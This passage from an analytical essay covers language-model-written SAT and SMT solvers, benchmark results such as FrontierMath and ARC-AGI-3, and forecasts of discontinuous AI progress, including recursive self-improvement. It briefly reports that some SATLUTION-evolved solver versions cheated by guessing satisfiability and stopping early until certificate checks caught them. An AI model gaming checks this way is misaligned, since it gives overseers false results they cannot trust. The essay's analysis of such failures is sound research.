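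Compressed scores remain a problem, and they now make it harder to find improvements. The 2025 competition results implied that a solver finishes about 80 more problems for each tenfold increase in running time. At that rate, a solver that is 5 percent faster finishes only one or two more of 400 problems. A loop that selects changes by solve count will therefore miss some real improvements and keep some changes that scored better by chance.

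### From single functions to the 2025 winner

Early attempts gave the model only small parts of a solver to change. *AutoSAT* (2024) treats writing a complete CDCL solver from scratch as impractical because modern solvers are too long and complex for a model to work on at once. It has the model improve individual heuristics, the rules of thumb for decisions such as which variable to guess next. According to Green, Le Goues and Brown's *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), AutoSAT and a related system, AutoModSAT, both start from a simplified solver, let the model change at most nine heuristics and tune the result for particular families of problems. AutoModSAT's developers reported better results than Kissat and CaDiCaL on several sets of problems.

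A similar approach won the 2025 SAT Competition. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution and Large Language Model Collaboration*, explain how they made AE-Kissat-MAB, the main-track winner. They ran three language models in a loop. ChatGPT-4.5 generated strategies, DeepSeek-R1 analysed them and Claude 3.7 wrote the code. The loop produced three solvers, each with changes mainly to one function of Kissat or of a Kissat variant:

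- "bump" changes how much weight recent conflicts get when the solver scores variables.
- "rescale" changes how the solver shrinks those scores when they grow too large.
- "MAB" changes the multi-armed bandit that switches between two rules for picking variables.

The MAB version won. The evidence for its origin is a repost of the team's description on a Chinese programming blog, which is a weaker source than the competition's official volume of solver descriptions, Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), *Proceedings of SAT Competition 2025*. But other researchers agree that language models were involved. The SAT researcher Alexander Nadel calls AE-Kissat-MAB the "LLM-empowered 2025 winner" in the summary of a survey talk, Nadel (2026), *SAT Solving*, and Green and colleagues list it among the solvers that people have optimised with language models.

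By 2025, deep learning had therefore produced a winner of the SAT competition's main track, by writing solver code rather than guiding the search. Performance did not jump, since AE-Kissat-MAB beat the runner-up, Kissat-public from Biere's group, by only six problems. Luck could account for part of that lead, because 26 sequential solvers competed. AE-Kissat-MAB's two sibling solvers finished outside the top three overall, although one of them, the bump version, came third on unsatisfiable problems.

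### SATLUTION, step by step

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, by a team mostly from NVIDIA, describes SATLUTION, a much larger version of the same loop in which the model may edit an entire solver. The team gave it five solvers from the 2024 competition as seeds: the winning Kissat, two variants of Kissat with a bandit, BreakID-Kissat and AMSAT. The team also wrote rules that covered basic facts about SAT solving, listed forbidden coding patterns, and banned running several solvers side by side or using tricks that work only for particular problems. One Claude model did the planning and another did the coding.

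Each cycle went as follows:

1. The planning model studied the code and the earlier results, and wrote down what to change and why.
2. The coding model edited the solver.
3. A script compiled it and ran it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors.
4. The solver then attempted a larger set of problems with known answers. A checker tested every assignment and every proof of unsatisfiability.
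5. If it passed, it ran on all 400 problems of the 2024 competition.
6. The models received the results, including how many problems the solver had finished within 300 seconds, 600 seconds and so on. They used any new kind of failure to add to the rules.

Running all 400 problems could take one processor up to 23 days. The team used 800 processor nodes, so it could test two versions at once and get results within 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes.

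Progress was fastest in the first five to ten cycles. After about 50, the new solvers began to beat the 2025 winner on the 2024 problems, and the team stopped at 70. The checks caught 11 versions that crashed on some problems, 4 that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs and 9 that were much slower than before. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without the written rules, 7 versions failed and 8 were significantly worse. Some versions guessed that a formula was satisfiable and stopped early, a kind of cheating that certificates are meant to catch.

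The choice of score affected what the models produced. For the first 33 cycles, the team gave them solve counts but not PAR-2, worried that they would find odd ways to exploit a single competition score. The solvers then improved mostly on unsatisfiable problems. After the team introduced PAR-2 and the finer time limits, the work shifted to satisfiable problems, where a solver could save more time.

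The 2025 problems were the real test because none of the feedback had come from them. The team ran its solvers and the top two entrants on its own machines.

| Solver | Solved in the team's runs | Solved in the official competition |
|---|---|---|
| SATLUTION, best three versions | 347, 345 and 344 | did not enter |
| AE-Kissat-MAB | 334 | 327 |
| Kissat-public | 331 | 321 |

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* describes the 2025 winners as "human-designed", but elsewhere it calls one of them, AE-Kissat-MAB, an "evolved solver". The margin of 13 problems is therefore between two solvers that language models helped to write. Kissat-public, which SATLUTION beat by 16 problems, is the better comparison with human work.

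At 80 problems per band, 16 problems correspond to a speed-up of about 1.6 times. The SAT winners of 2012 to 2019 got about 14 percent faster each year, so this is roughly three and a half years of progress. That is a good result for a few weeks of work, but people made a larger improvement in 2020.

The figures have some weaknesses. Moving to the team's machines let AE-Kissat-MAB solve seven more problems and Kissat-public ten more, so hardware shifts the counts by almost as much as SATLUTION's margin, though the ranking of the top entrants stayed the same. The team doesn't explain whether it picked its best three versions by their 2024 or 2025 results. If it used the 2025 results, picking the best of dozens would inflate the numbers a little. Nobody has run SATLUTION's solvers under the official memory limit, which caused trouble for several entrants in 2025.

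The process was less autonomous than the paper's title suggests. Without human help, the models often got stuck on wrong answers and memory errors. The system worked best when people stepped in, and in later stages people chose the overall strategy while the models wrote the code. People had also written the checking and scoring programs beforehand.

The work was still cheap. The language models cost $1,938, and the benchmark runs took about 90,000 processor hours, which the team valued at $9,000 to $13,500.

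### A new solver for each family of problems

By September 2026, writing a whole solver from scratch no longer looked impractical, as long as it only had to work on one kind of problem. Green and colleagues took 189 families of formulas from a database that covers more than twenty years of competition submissions. For each family, they gave a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, 80 percent of the formulas, asked it to write a solver for them, and kept the other 20 percent for testing. On average, a solver took an hour and a half and cost $37, or about $7,000 for all 189.

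Many of these specialists reconstruct the problem that the formula encodes and solve it directly, without CDCL. For example, one family of formulas encodes the question of whether a set of rooks can stand on a chessboard without attacking each other. The specialist detects the board, counts more rooks than rows, and concludes that no placement exists. A general solver has only a long list of clauses and must search through their consequences. According to SAtRes, Fichte and colleagues presented related work at a SAT workshop in July 2026, using AI agents to reconstruct the original problem from a plain formula.

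Green's team compared the specialists with the best of four past competition winners on each family. The specialists matched or beat that winner on 64 percent of families. They were 12 times faster on average, or 5 times faster when certificate-checking time is included. They were at least 100 times faster on 27 percent of families, or on 14 percent with checking time included.

Checking the proofs that make untrusted solver code usable takes away much of the gain from a faster search. Codel and colleagues noted in 2025 that checking a proof takes roughly as long as finding it. Suppose both take 100 seconds, and a specialist solver finds a proof in 1 second that still takes 100 seconds to check. The total falls from 200 seconds to 101, so a search that is 100 times faster makes the whole process only about twice as fast. Specialist solvers therefore need shorter proofs as well as faster searches.

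A fivefold speed-up equals about 12 years of SAT progress at 14 percent a year. If it applied to all competition problems, it would add about 56 to the solve count at 80 problems per band, far more than any winner from 2012 to 2022 gained in a year. This is the closest thing to a jump in recent SAT results, but the test problems came from the same families as the training problems, which the specialized solvers were built for. A problem from a new family would need a new solver or a general one to fall back on. The baseline also left out special-purpose programs written by people, who could have written one that counts rooks too.

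Scheduling has seen similar results. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) covers problems in which each job has to pass through several machines in a fixed order and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. On three established families of these problems, coding agents found better schedules than any published before, using only open-source tools and their own code.

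An agent wrote one job-shop solver in a single 101.6-minute session for $10. Without further changes, the solver improved the best known schedule for all ten problems in its family and established the optimal value for two. On large problems with a structure that a program can exploit, the agents' solvers matched or beat two commercial ones, CP Optimizer and Hexaly, given the same budget. Their advantage was greatest where general-purpose solvers didn't use that structure. This resembles earlier results in integer programming, where learned methods gained most on near-identical problems, but the agents didn't have to train a network on thousands of examples.

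### General solvers with no human-written code

A general solver is a harder test because it has to accept any problem written in its input language. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build one for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends SAT with statements about things like numbers and functions. They chose the part of SMT that deals with equality. A typical problem combines a = b with f(a) ≠ f(b), which is impossible for any function f.

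The two researchers wrote none of the code and barely looked at it. Their solver still contains a good deal of human work, because it uses CaDiCaL to search over true and false values. The agent at first ignored the instruction to use CaDiCaL and wrote its own crude SAT solver, then switched to CaDiCaL when the researchers asked again.

The agent could implement a published algorithm for reasoning about equality, but the first version of its solver couldn't handle "and" and "or", and later it failed to simplify t = t to true. The agent fixed most bugs once it had a failing example, so the researchers had it write a program that generated random formulas and compared the solver's answers with an established solver's.

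On the standard problems, with a limit of 180 seconds, the new solver finished 7,468, while two mature solvers, z3 and cvc5, finished 7,500 and 7,494. The counts are close partly because most of the problems are easy. The solvers differed more in speed, with the new solver within a second of the fastest on 6,486 problems, against 7,491 for z3.

The system did badly when asked to prove in Lean that the unsatisfiable problems had no solution. Lean accepted proofs for 285 of 4,169, or about 7 percent. Most of the other attempts ran out of time or stalled on a step that Lean's automatic tools could not complete. Lean found no wrong proofs, but for the remaining 93 percent the evidence that the answers are right comes mainly from testing. In SAT, by contrast, proof formats and checkers existed before language models did. People had to build those tools first, and fields without them can't simply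 let a model write code and discard whatever fails.

*Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* describes a related test in which language models built CoreForge, the MaxSAT solver mentioned earlier, from research papers instead of an existing solver's code. CoreForge remains behind the best hand-engineered solvers, as one would expect if much of a good solver's speed comes from details that papers rarely include, such as how the solver lays out its data in memory.

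### The AI sub-tracks of 2026

After a solver tuned by language models won at the 2025 SAT Competition, the organisers' 2026 rules put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in their own sub-tracks within each track. These solvers face the same limits and proof requirements as the others. The best one in each sub-track gets an award, but none can win the regular prizes.

Their scores would therefore be directly comparable with the 276 problems that the main-track winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved. SAtRes, whose account of the competition includes one of the organisers' slides, gives no scores for the AI sub-tracks, and no other published figures have turned up, so we can't yet say how far ahead or behind the AI-made solvers were.

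The only available claim is from Green and colleagues, who report that a general-purpose solver assembled from more than a hundred of their early specialists won "the SAT track" in 2026. They probably mean the ranking on satisfiable formulas, which the competition keeps separate from the ranking on unsatisfiable ones, because the regular main-track prize went to satsuma-iter+kissat. The solver may have beaten all entrants or only other AI-generated solvers. Either way, it must have been competitive on a mixed set of problems, which the family-by-family tests could not show. Without its solve count, the size of its advantage is unknown.

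### New ideas, recombination or tuning

The changes in AE-Kissat-MAB are mostly tuning. Its bandit goes back to the 2021 winner, and the language models changed how it adjusts its choices. SATLUTION looks more like recombination. Its solvers acquired symmetry breaking from BreakID, which was in one of the seeds, and more bandits, including one that decides how much effort to put into shortening learned clauses. A few changes are more inventive, such as choosing among several candidate clauses after each conflict, but the team found that this brought modest gains that depended on the problem.

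The team couldn't say which of these changes mattered, because the new code ran to more than 10,000 lines and its parts depended on each other too much to switch off one at a time. A useful control would have been to give an ordinary parameter tuner the same five solvers and the same 90,000 processor hours, then credit the language models only with gains beyond what it found. Without that control, some of the improvement may just reflect a lot of testing. The team also said that its models lacked ideas specific to SAT and needed people to supply direction, which again suggests recombination.

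The SMT solver is the best example of something more. Some standard problems contain a chain of choices, such as either x = y and y = z, or x = w and w = z. Both options imply x = z, but a typical solver can't use that fact unless it already appears in the formula, so it may try all 2ⁿ combinations in a chain of n links. Janota and Olšák described the problem to the agent in a few sentences and asked for a way around it. The agent had the solver work out which equalities hold in every option and add them to the formula before the search starts. The problems then took almost no time. People had spotted the difficulty and suggested where in the solver to fix it, but the agent came up with the method.

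It may also have come from the agent's training data. Language models learn from public text, which includes decades of papers on solvers, the code of past winners and the competition's own results. Green's team counts this as an advantage, and it is for anyone who just wants a faster solver, since a remembered trick works as well as a new one. But the source of the idea matters for predicting future progress, because gains from combining published ideas will shrink once the models have combined most of them.

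The risk differs between the studies. SATLUTION's models were probably trained too early to have seen the code of the 2025 entrants. But 216 of the 400 problems in 2025 were older submissions or came from the anniversary collection, and solver developers had worked on many of those for years. The 184 new problems would be a cleaner test, but SATLUTION reports separate results only for satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems, not for old and new ones.

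The specialist solvers are more exposed to contamination from training data, because GPT-5.6 Sol came later and the 189 families are all public. Holding back 20 percent of the formulas stops the agent from memorising answers, but the model may still have been trained on a paper that gives a method for the whole family. Another test would be whether a model trained before a known advance rediscovers the idea, but a model that old would also write much worse code.

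Each year's new competition families are probably the best available check, since nobody has written about them when the models are trained. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* also recommends running successive models on the same tasks, with the same tools and time, and reporting every run. Reporting every run would change how some of these results look, since SATLUTION's headline numbers come from its three best versions, and Ding's team entered three solvers, one of which won.

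## Which explanations predict where AI progress will jump next?

So far the explanations have only had to fit fields whose outcomes people already knew. To help with forecasting, each one needs a factor that people can measure before a field changes, and a possible result that would count against the explanation.

### Five forecasts that could fail

| Explanation | What to measure beforehand | Forecast | What would count against it |
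|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of advice | Time per model call, time per search step, and how many steps good advice could save | Learned guidance helps where steps are slow or one call serves many steps | A large gain from a network that a CDCL solver calls at every guess |
| Supply of problems | How much of a network's advantage survives on a family of problems it has not seen | Gains come first to organisations that solve near-identical problems every day | A network trained on old families wins a contest made of new ones |
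| Room above the incumbent | The gap between the best program and people, or the wasted work in a solver's proofs | Large gains where the gap is large | Large, broad gains where the gap looked small |
| Hardware fit | Speed of the best method that splits into uniform, independent work | The curve bends soon after such a method catches the incumbent | No bend, even after such a method has overtaken the incumbent |
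| Score scale | How widely the test problems differ in difficulty | Scores creep up on mixed sets and shoot up on sets of similar difficulty | A steep rise on a very mixed set |

The break-even formula for learned guidance is arithmetic, but the claim that guidance rarely cuts the number of search steps a hundredfold could turn out to be false. The formula also suggests that change will be gradual. If network calls became twice as fast every year, the 101-fold reduction in search steps that the earlier example required would fall to 51-fold after one year and to about fourfold after five. Networks would therefore start to speed up search on one kind of problem after another.

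The explanations can also lead to conflicting predictions about the same field. Puzzle games with secret rules offer few problems to train on, which should slow progress. But if people solve the games easily and programs don't, programs have a lot of room to improve.

### Does easy checking slow progress or speed it up?

The sharpest conflict is over exact checking. If cheap, exact feedback rewards fast classical search, then fields that have it should resist deep learning. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, claims nearly the opposite. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to do the task. Sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check, while anyone can propose a new diet but testing it takes years. Wei lists five properties that make training easier:

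- Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the answer.
- The check can rank answers, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei thinks these properties matter so much because a network learns most when it can take many training steps and each one carries a lot of information. He expects AI to solve, within the next few years, any solvable problem that has all five. That forecast has a rough date, but it is hard to disprove, because if AI fails to solve a problem, anyone can say the problem was never solvable.

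SAT seems to have had these properties for decades, but its progress did not speed up as the law would suggest. Wei would presumably point to timing, because he ties the law to reinforcement learning that works on many kinds of task, which he regards as recent. SAT is also harder to check than it looks, since checking a proof takes about as long as finding it, and SATLUTION needed up to 23 processor-days to score one version of a solver.

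Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* removes part of the conflict by separating problems a program can check directly, such as a coding task that comes with its own tests, from those it can check only with an answer key, as in competition mathematics. On directly checkable problems, a classical search program can also guess and check, so a model has to beat it. An answer key helps only during training. New problems come without one, so guessing faster gains nothing. The verifier's law should therefore hold most clearly for problems with answer keys. For directly checkable problems, the fit to past cases suggests that whether the law holds depends on how good the existing quick rules are.

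### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an answer-key test made up of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader compares that answer with the known one.

| Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Original | 2% |
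| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | about 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 72.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Corrected | 98% |

The Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the GPT-5 Pro score from its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the GPT-5.4 Pro score from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the last figure. The two GPT-5.5 scores come from a company blog, Digital Applied (2026), which is a weaker source.

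The rise from 38 to 98 percent overstates the gain because the problems changed between the two scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. GPT-5.5's score doubled with no change to the model. Its 35 percent on the original set is about 17 of the 48 private problems. If all 17 stayed in the set and the model now got credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of 41, or 71 percent. The corrections can therefore explain nearly all of the doubling, and chance variation between runs could explain the rest. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same.

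Epoch AI had also raised the token limit per problem tenfold in November 2025, because models kept running out. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. This doesn't seem to have inflated GPT-5.4 Pro's score, since the model solved 25 percent of those problems and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch AI held back.

Even with these corrections, progress was very fast. In a May 2026 copy of Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders put the chance of a score of 90 percent or more by the end of the year at about 4 percent. They thought a score of 60 to 80 percent was most likely, with a 57 percent chance. Astra passed 90 percent in September. Scores on updated versions of the test counted, so the corrections contributed to the traders' error, but a model that solves about 40 of 41 problems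 would have surprised most of them anyway.

This result fits the verifier's law. It also fits the forecast about score scales, because Tier 4 problems are all near the top of the difficulty range, so a model that can solve one is close to solving many. Extra guessing didn't produce the gains, because later models solved problems that repeated attempts by earlier ones had not. On the easier tiers, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved.

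AI Impacts' ten-year threshold doesn't work for a test like this. The best scores in the table rose from 2 to 19 percent in about four months. At that pace, going from 0 to 100 percent would take about two years, so no result could count as a ten-year discontinuity.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored about 0.5 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, in the foundation's tests.

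In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, the software through which models normally play, and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that these features tripled the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

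Changing the test software raised the score by 37 points, more than the 32.5-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and Astra. With the Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on its reasoning effort setting, but with the adapter it never scored below 96.7 percent. Poor memory between moves had been hiding much of what the model could do.

The games are a good test of the supply explanation against the room explanation, and the results favour room. Astra learned the private games quickly even though they were new to it, whereas the networks in Vampire usually made the prover worse on unfamiliar collections. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra was trained on similar games, so the supply explanation could still be right.

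ARC Prize had itself wrongly expected that a program able to solve the games would still need many more actions than a person. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as nearly binary, in that a model plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands how a game works. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote maze solvers and other search programs for individual games, so the model worked out the rules and left the search to ordinary software.

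All of these games have fixed rules and definite goals, which is partly why ARC Prize says the result is not proof of general intelligence.

### Checkable problems that have barely moved

Unsolved problems are a harder test of Wei's forecast. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so checking is exact and needs no answer key. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

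Spending more money helped a little. Extra attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total from 2 results to 5, at a cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. Astra settled one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four, while 56 conjectures remained unsettled after a total of 172 attempts.

These conjectures have four of Wei's five properties but lack the last, because Lean rejects a nearly complete proof just as it rejects nonsense. Wei suggests averaging pass/fail results over many problems to get a graded score, but that score gives no signal while a model fails every problem. Researchers can train a model on easier problems and hope that the skill carries over, as they did with AlphaProof. Astra's two results show that it sometimes does.

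The test may also understate what models can do. A model may find an argument but run out of money formalising standard results that Lean's library lacks, and some of the conjectures may be far beyond anyone. So 2 out of 68 doesn't refute the verifier's law, but it shows that easy checking alone is a poor guide to when a problem will be solved. Rerunning the same 68 problems each year, at the same budget, would be a fair test of the claim about "the next few years".

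### Chip design

One stage of chip design places large blocks, such as memories, on the chip's surface. A program can estimate the wire length almost instantly, but checking whether the finished chip meets its speed and power targets takes hours or days of further computation. Classical placement programs mostly use the quick estimate.

Google researchers reported in 2021 that a network trained by reinforcement learning matched or beat human engineers at laying out computer chips. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found that simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes and keeps mostly those that improve the result, did as well or better on many designs. Google replied that they had skipped the network's pre-training and used too little computing power.

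The explanation based on evaluation time allows for gains in chip placement, because a network call takes far less time than the full evaluation. The other explanations together suggest adoption without a jump, because companies keep their designs private, graphics processors already run some classical placers, and decades of engineering have probably left room for gains of only a few percent on each design. An independent group could settle the question by placing the same unseen designs with each method, finishing them all with the same commercial tools, and comparing speed, power, area and computing time. Scores based on the quick estimate would not settle it.

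### Software verification

Software verification proves that a program does what its specification requires. The difficult step is often inventing a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats a loop. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the entries read so far. Harder programs need less obvious invariants, and there are infinitely many candidates, as with the (a − b)² in the Lean example.

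The fast-search explanation predicts that program verification will resist a sharp change, because checking is exact and verification tools already use fast solvers. Almost everything else points to a sharp change. Existing rules for guessing invariants are weak, a model call takes little time compared with a week of an engineer's work, and plenty of public code can be turned into practice problems. Of the four cases, program verification most resembles formal mathematics.

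Specifications could still hold the field back. As with formal statements in Lean, no checker can confirm that a specification matches what its author intended. The most useful measurement would therefore be hours of human work per thousand lines of verified code, on programs and specifications written after the model's training ended. If models prove nearly everything and the hours hardly fall, writing specifications was the bottleneck.

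### Integer programming

Commercial integer programming solvers have become 16 to 22 percent faster each year. At that rate, a solver released one year after its predecessor would have to be 5 to 9 times faster to count as a ten-year discontinuity. That threshold is demanding but not absurd, since learned methods have already exceeded it on single applications.

Search steps are slow here, which favours learned guidance, but the supply explanation predicts only small gains on the mixed problems in public benchmarks. Strong existing solvers also suggest small gains, because outsiders, including language models, can't build on the best solvers' secret code. Under the hardware explanation, graphics processors could speed up the whole search, instead of only its first linear program, if someone finds a fast way to restart a first-order method after each branch.

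Someone could run successive yearly versions of the commercial solvers on one machine, using two sets of problems that the developers had never seen, one mixed and one from a single application. A jump in performance on the mixed set would be strong evidence against the supply explanation.

### Automated AI research

AI research tasks vary widely in how easily their results can be checked. It is easy to check whether a piece of training code runs faster. Finding out whether a new training method still helps in the largest models can take weeks, many GPUs and several repeats, because results vary by chance. There may be no way to check the choice of which question to study. Wei's verifier's law therefore predicts that automation will start with the quick, measurable tasks and reach judgement about research directions last.

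The other explanations mostly favour rapid progress. The hardware fits by definition, and research papers and code provide many examples, although researchers seldom publish failed experiments. Nobody knows how much better than people a program could be at research, so the explanation based on room for improvement is hard to apply.

Mathematics suggests that AI use can spread before AI contributes much to results. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, but only 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

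The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance would be a better measure of whether AI research has sped up. In image recognition, it halved about every nine months. Ten-year discontinuities are again the wrong thing to look for, since a jump of that size in one year would need a 26,000-fold improvement. If the halving time fell from nine months to three, with the same number of researchers and the same computing power for experiments, that would be strong evidence of a speedup. If the computing power for experiments had also grown, the gain might just reflect more spending.

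### Are these fields a guide to AI in general?

Paul Christiano thinks progress in chess, SAT, factoring and image classification is a fair guide to progress in AI that helps with research. He contrasts these fields with multiplication, where a single mathematical idea can greatly reduce the computation needed. He argues that machine learning also advances through many small tricks, and that someone who knows how several fields progressed will forecast a new one better than someone who dismisses them all. He knows of very few sudden breakthroughs on problems that many people already cared about.

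Critics find the analogy weak. In SAT, factoring and linear optimisation, many specialists refine methods for one precisely stated problem, while modern AI owes much to fairly simple new designs that worked on many problems. The fields with clean records may also be a biased sample, because they had an obvious method early and could make progress straight away. Christiano accepts some of this about board games but thinks it mainly makes the data tidier.

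Factoring is an example of steady progress. According to AI Impacts' summary of Grace's survey, the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold. A jump ten years ahead of that trend would need a record about 60 digits longer than the previous year's. We may soon see whether the trend holds. The writer Zvi's *AI #197* reports joint statements by US agencies and large technology companies on recent cryptographic advances, with a call to move quickly to encryption that would resist quantum computers. Too few details are public to tell whether factoring has jumped or whether AI contributed.

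Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for sudden gains rests on feedback, which SAT and chess lacked. A better AI can help build the next AI, while a better chess program doesn't help anyone write chess programs. Suppose each improvement leads to r further improvements of the same size. One improvement made by people then yields 1 + r + r² + … in total, which equals 1/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. When r reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Yudkowsky has compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, where a small change in the pile makes the difference between a reaction that dies out and one that runs away.

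He also points to human evolution. Human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, and evolution had little time to change them, yet only humans reached the moon. And he thinks smooth curves for a model's average prediction error are little help in predicting which abilities will appear, or when.

Christiano replies that AI which is mediocre at research should arrive before AI which is excellent at it. In terms of the formula, r would pass through 0.5 and 0.8 on its way to 1, and people would notice research becoming two and then five times more productive. This is persuasive if r rises over years. If it went from 0.5 to 1 within a few months, people would still have some warning, but not much. The argument therefore depends on how fast r changes. The record of SAT solvers provides almost no evidence about that, because r was close to zero there until language models began to write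 solvers.

Christiano and Yudkowsky have one recorded disagreement whose outcome is now known. After their 2021 conversation, Christiano put about 8 percent on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky put at least 16 percent. Experimental models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence, and both men had thought the result unlikely.

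### How often technologies jump

To find a base rate for sudden progress in the history of technology, AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggested cases from readers, friends and a public bounty, and kept those for which it could find data (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). The researchers usually treated earlier progress as a straight line or steady percentage growth, and if it had clearly sped up, they started a new trend at the third point. A researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend.

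Of 38 trends, 12 had at least one robust jump worth a century or more of earlier progress. Ten events caused these jumps. Grace (2020) also lists five events that caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, with a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive.

The 32 percent is an upper limit for trends in general, because the researchers sought out jumps. People also overestimate how common jumps are. One participant in a later discussion listed technologies with probable jumps, and AI Impacts had already studied seven of those he rated as plausible big ones. It had found jumps in three.

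A third of trends had a jump, but some of the records cover centuries, so the rate per decade is much lower. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1 percent chance in any ten years. That average relies heavily on very old data and slow-moving fields, so it's probably too low for a technology as well funded as AI.

The kind of measurement made a large difference:

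| What the trend measured | Trends | With a jump of over 10 years | With a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 81% | 69% |
| A basic physical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 50% | 38% |
| How well a product does its job | 6 | 33% | 0% |
| Other | 8 | 13% | 13% |

Nuclear weapons, for example, don't clearly show a jump in explosive power per dollar. Solve counts and chess ratings are closest to the third row, so their smooth curves are roughly what we would expect from the history of technology, though six trends is a very small sample. Yudkowsky's argument is about AI that speeds up its own development, and none of the 38 trends involved a technology that did that to a comparable degree.

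Progress stayed faster after several of the jumps. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Annual gains in the air speed record went from 16 to 129 miles per hour after a single aircraft in 1956. Image recognition looks similar. AlexNet was a first step of only about three years of progress, followed by a decade of rapid gains. The size of the first step can therefore be misleading, so anyone watching the four live cases should compare the two or three years after a surprising result with the years before it.
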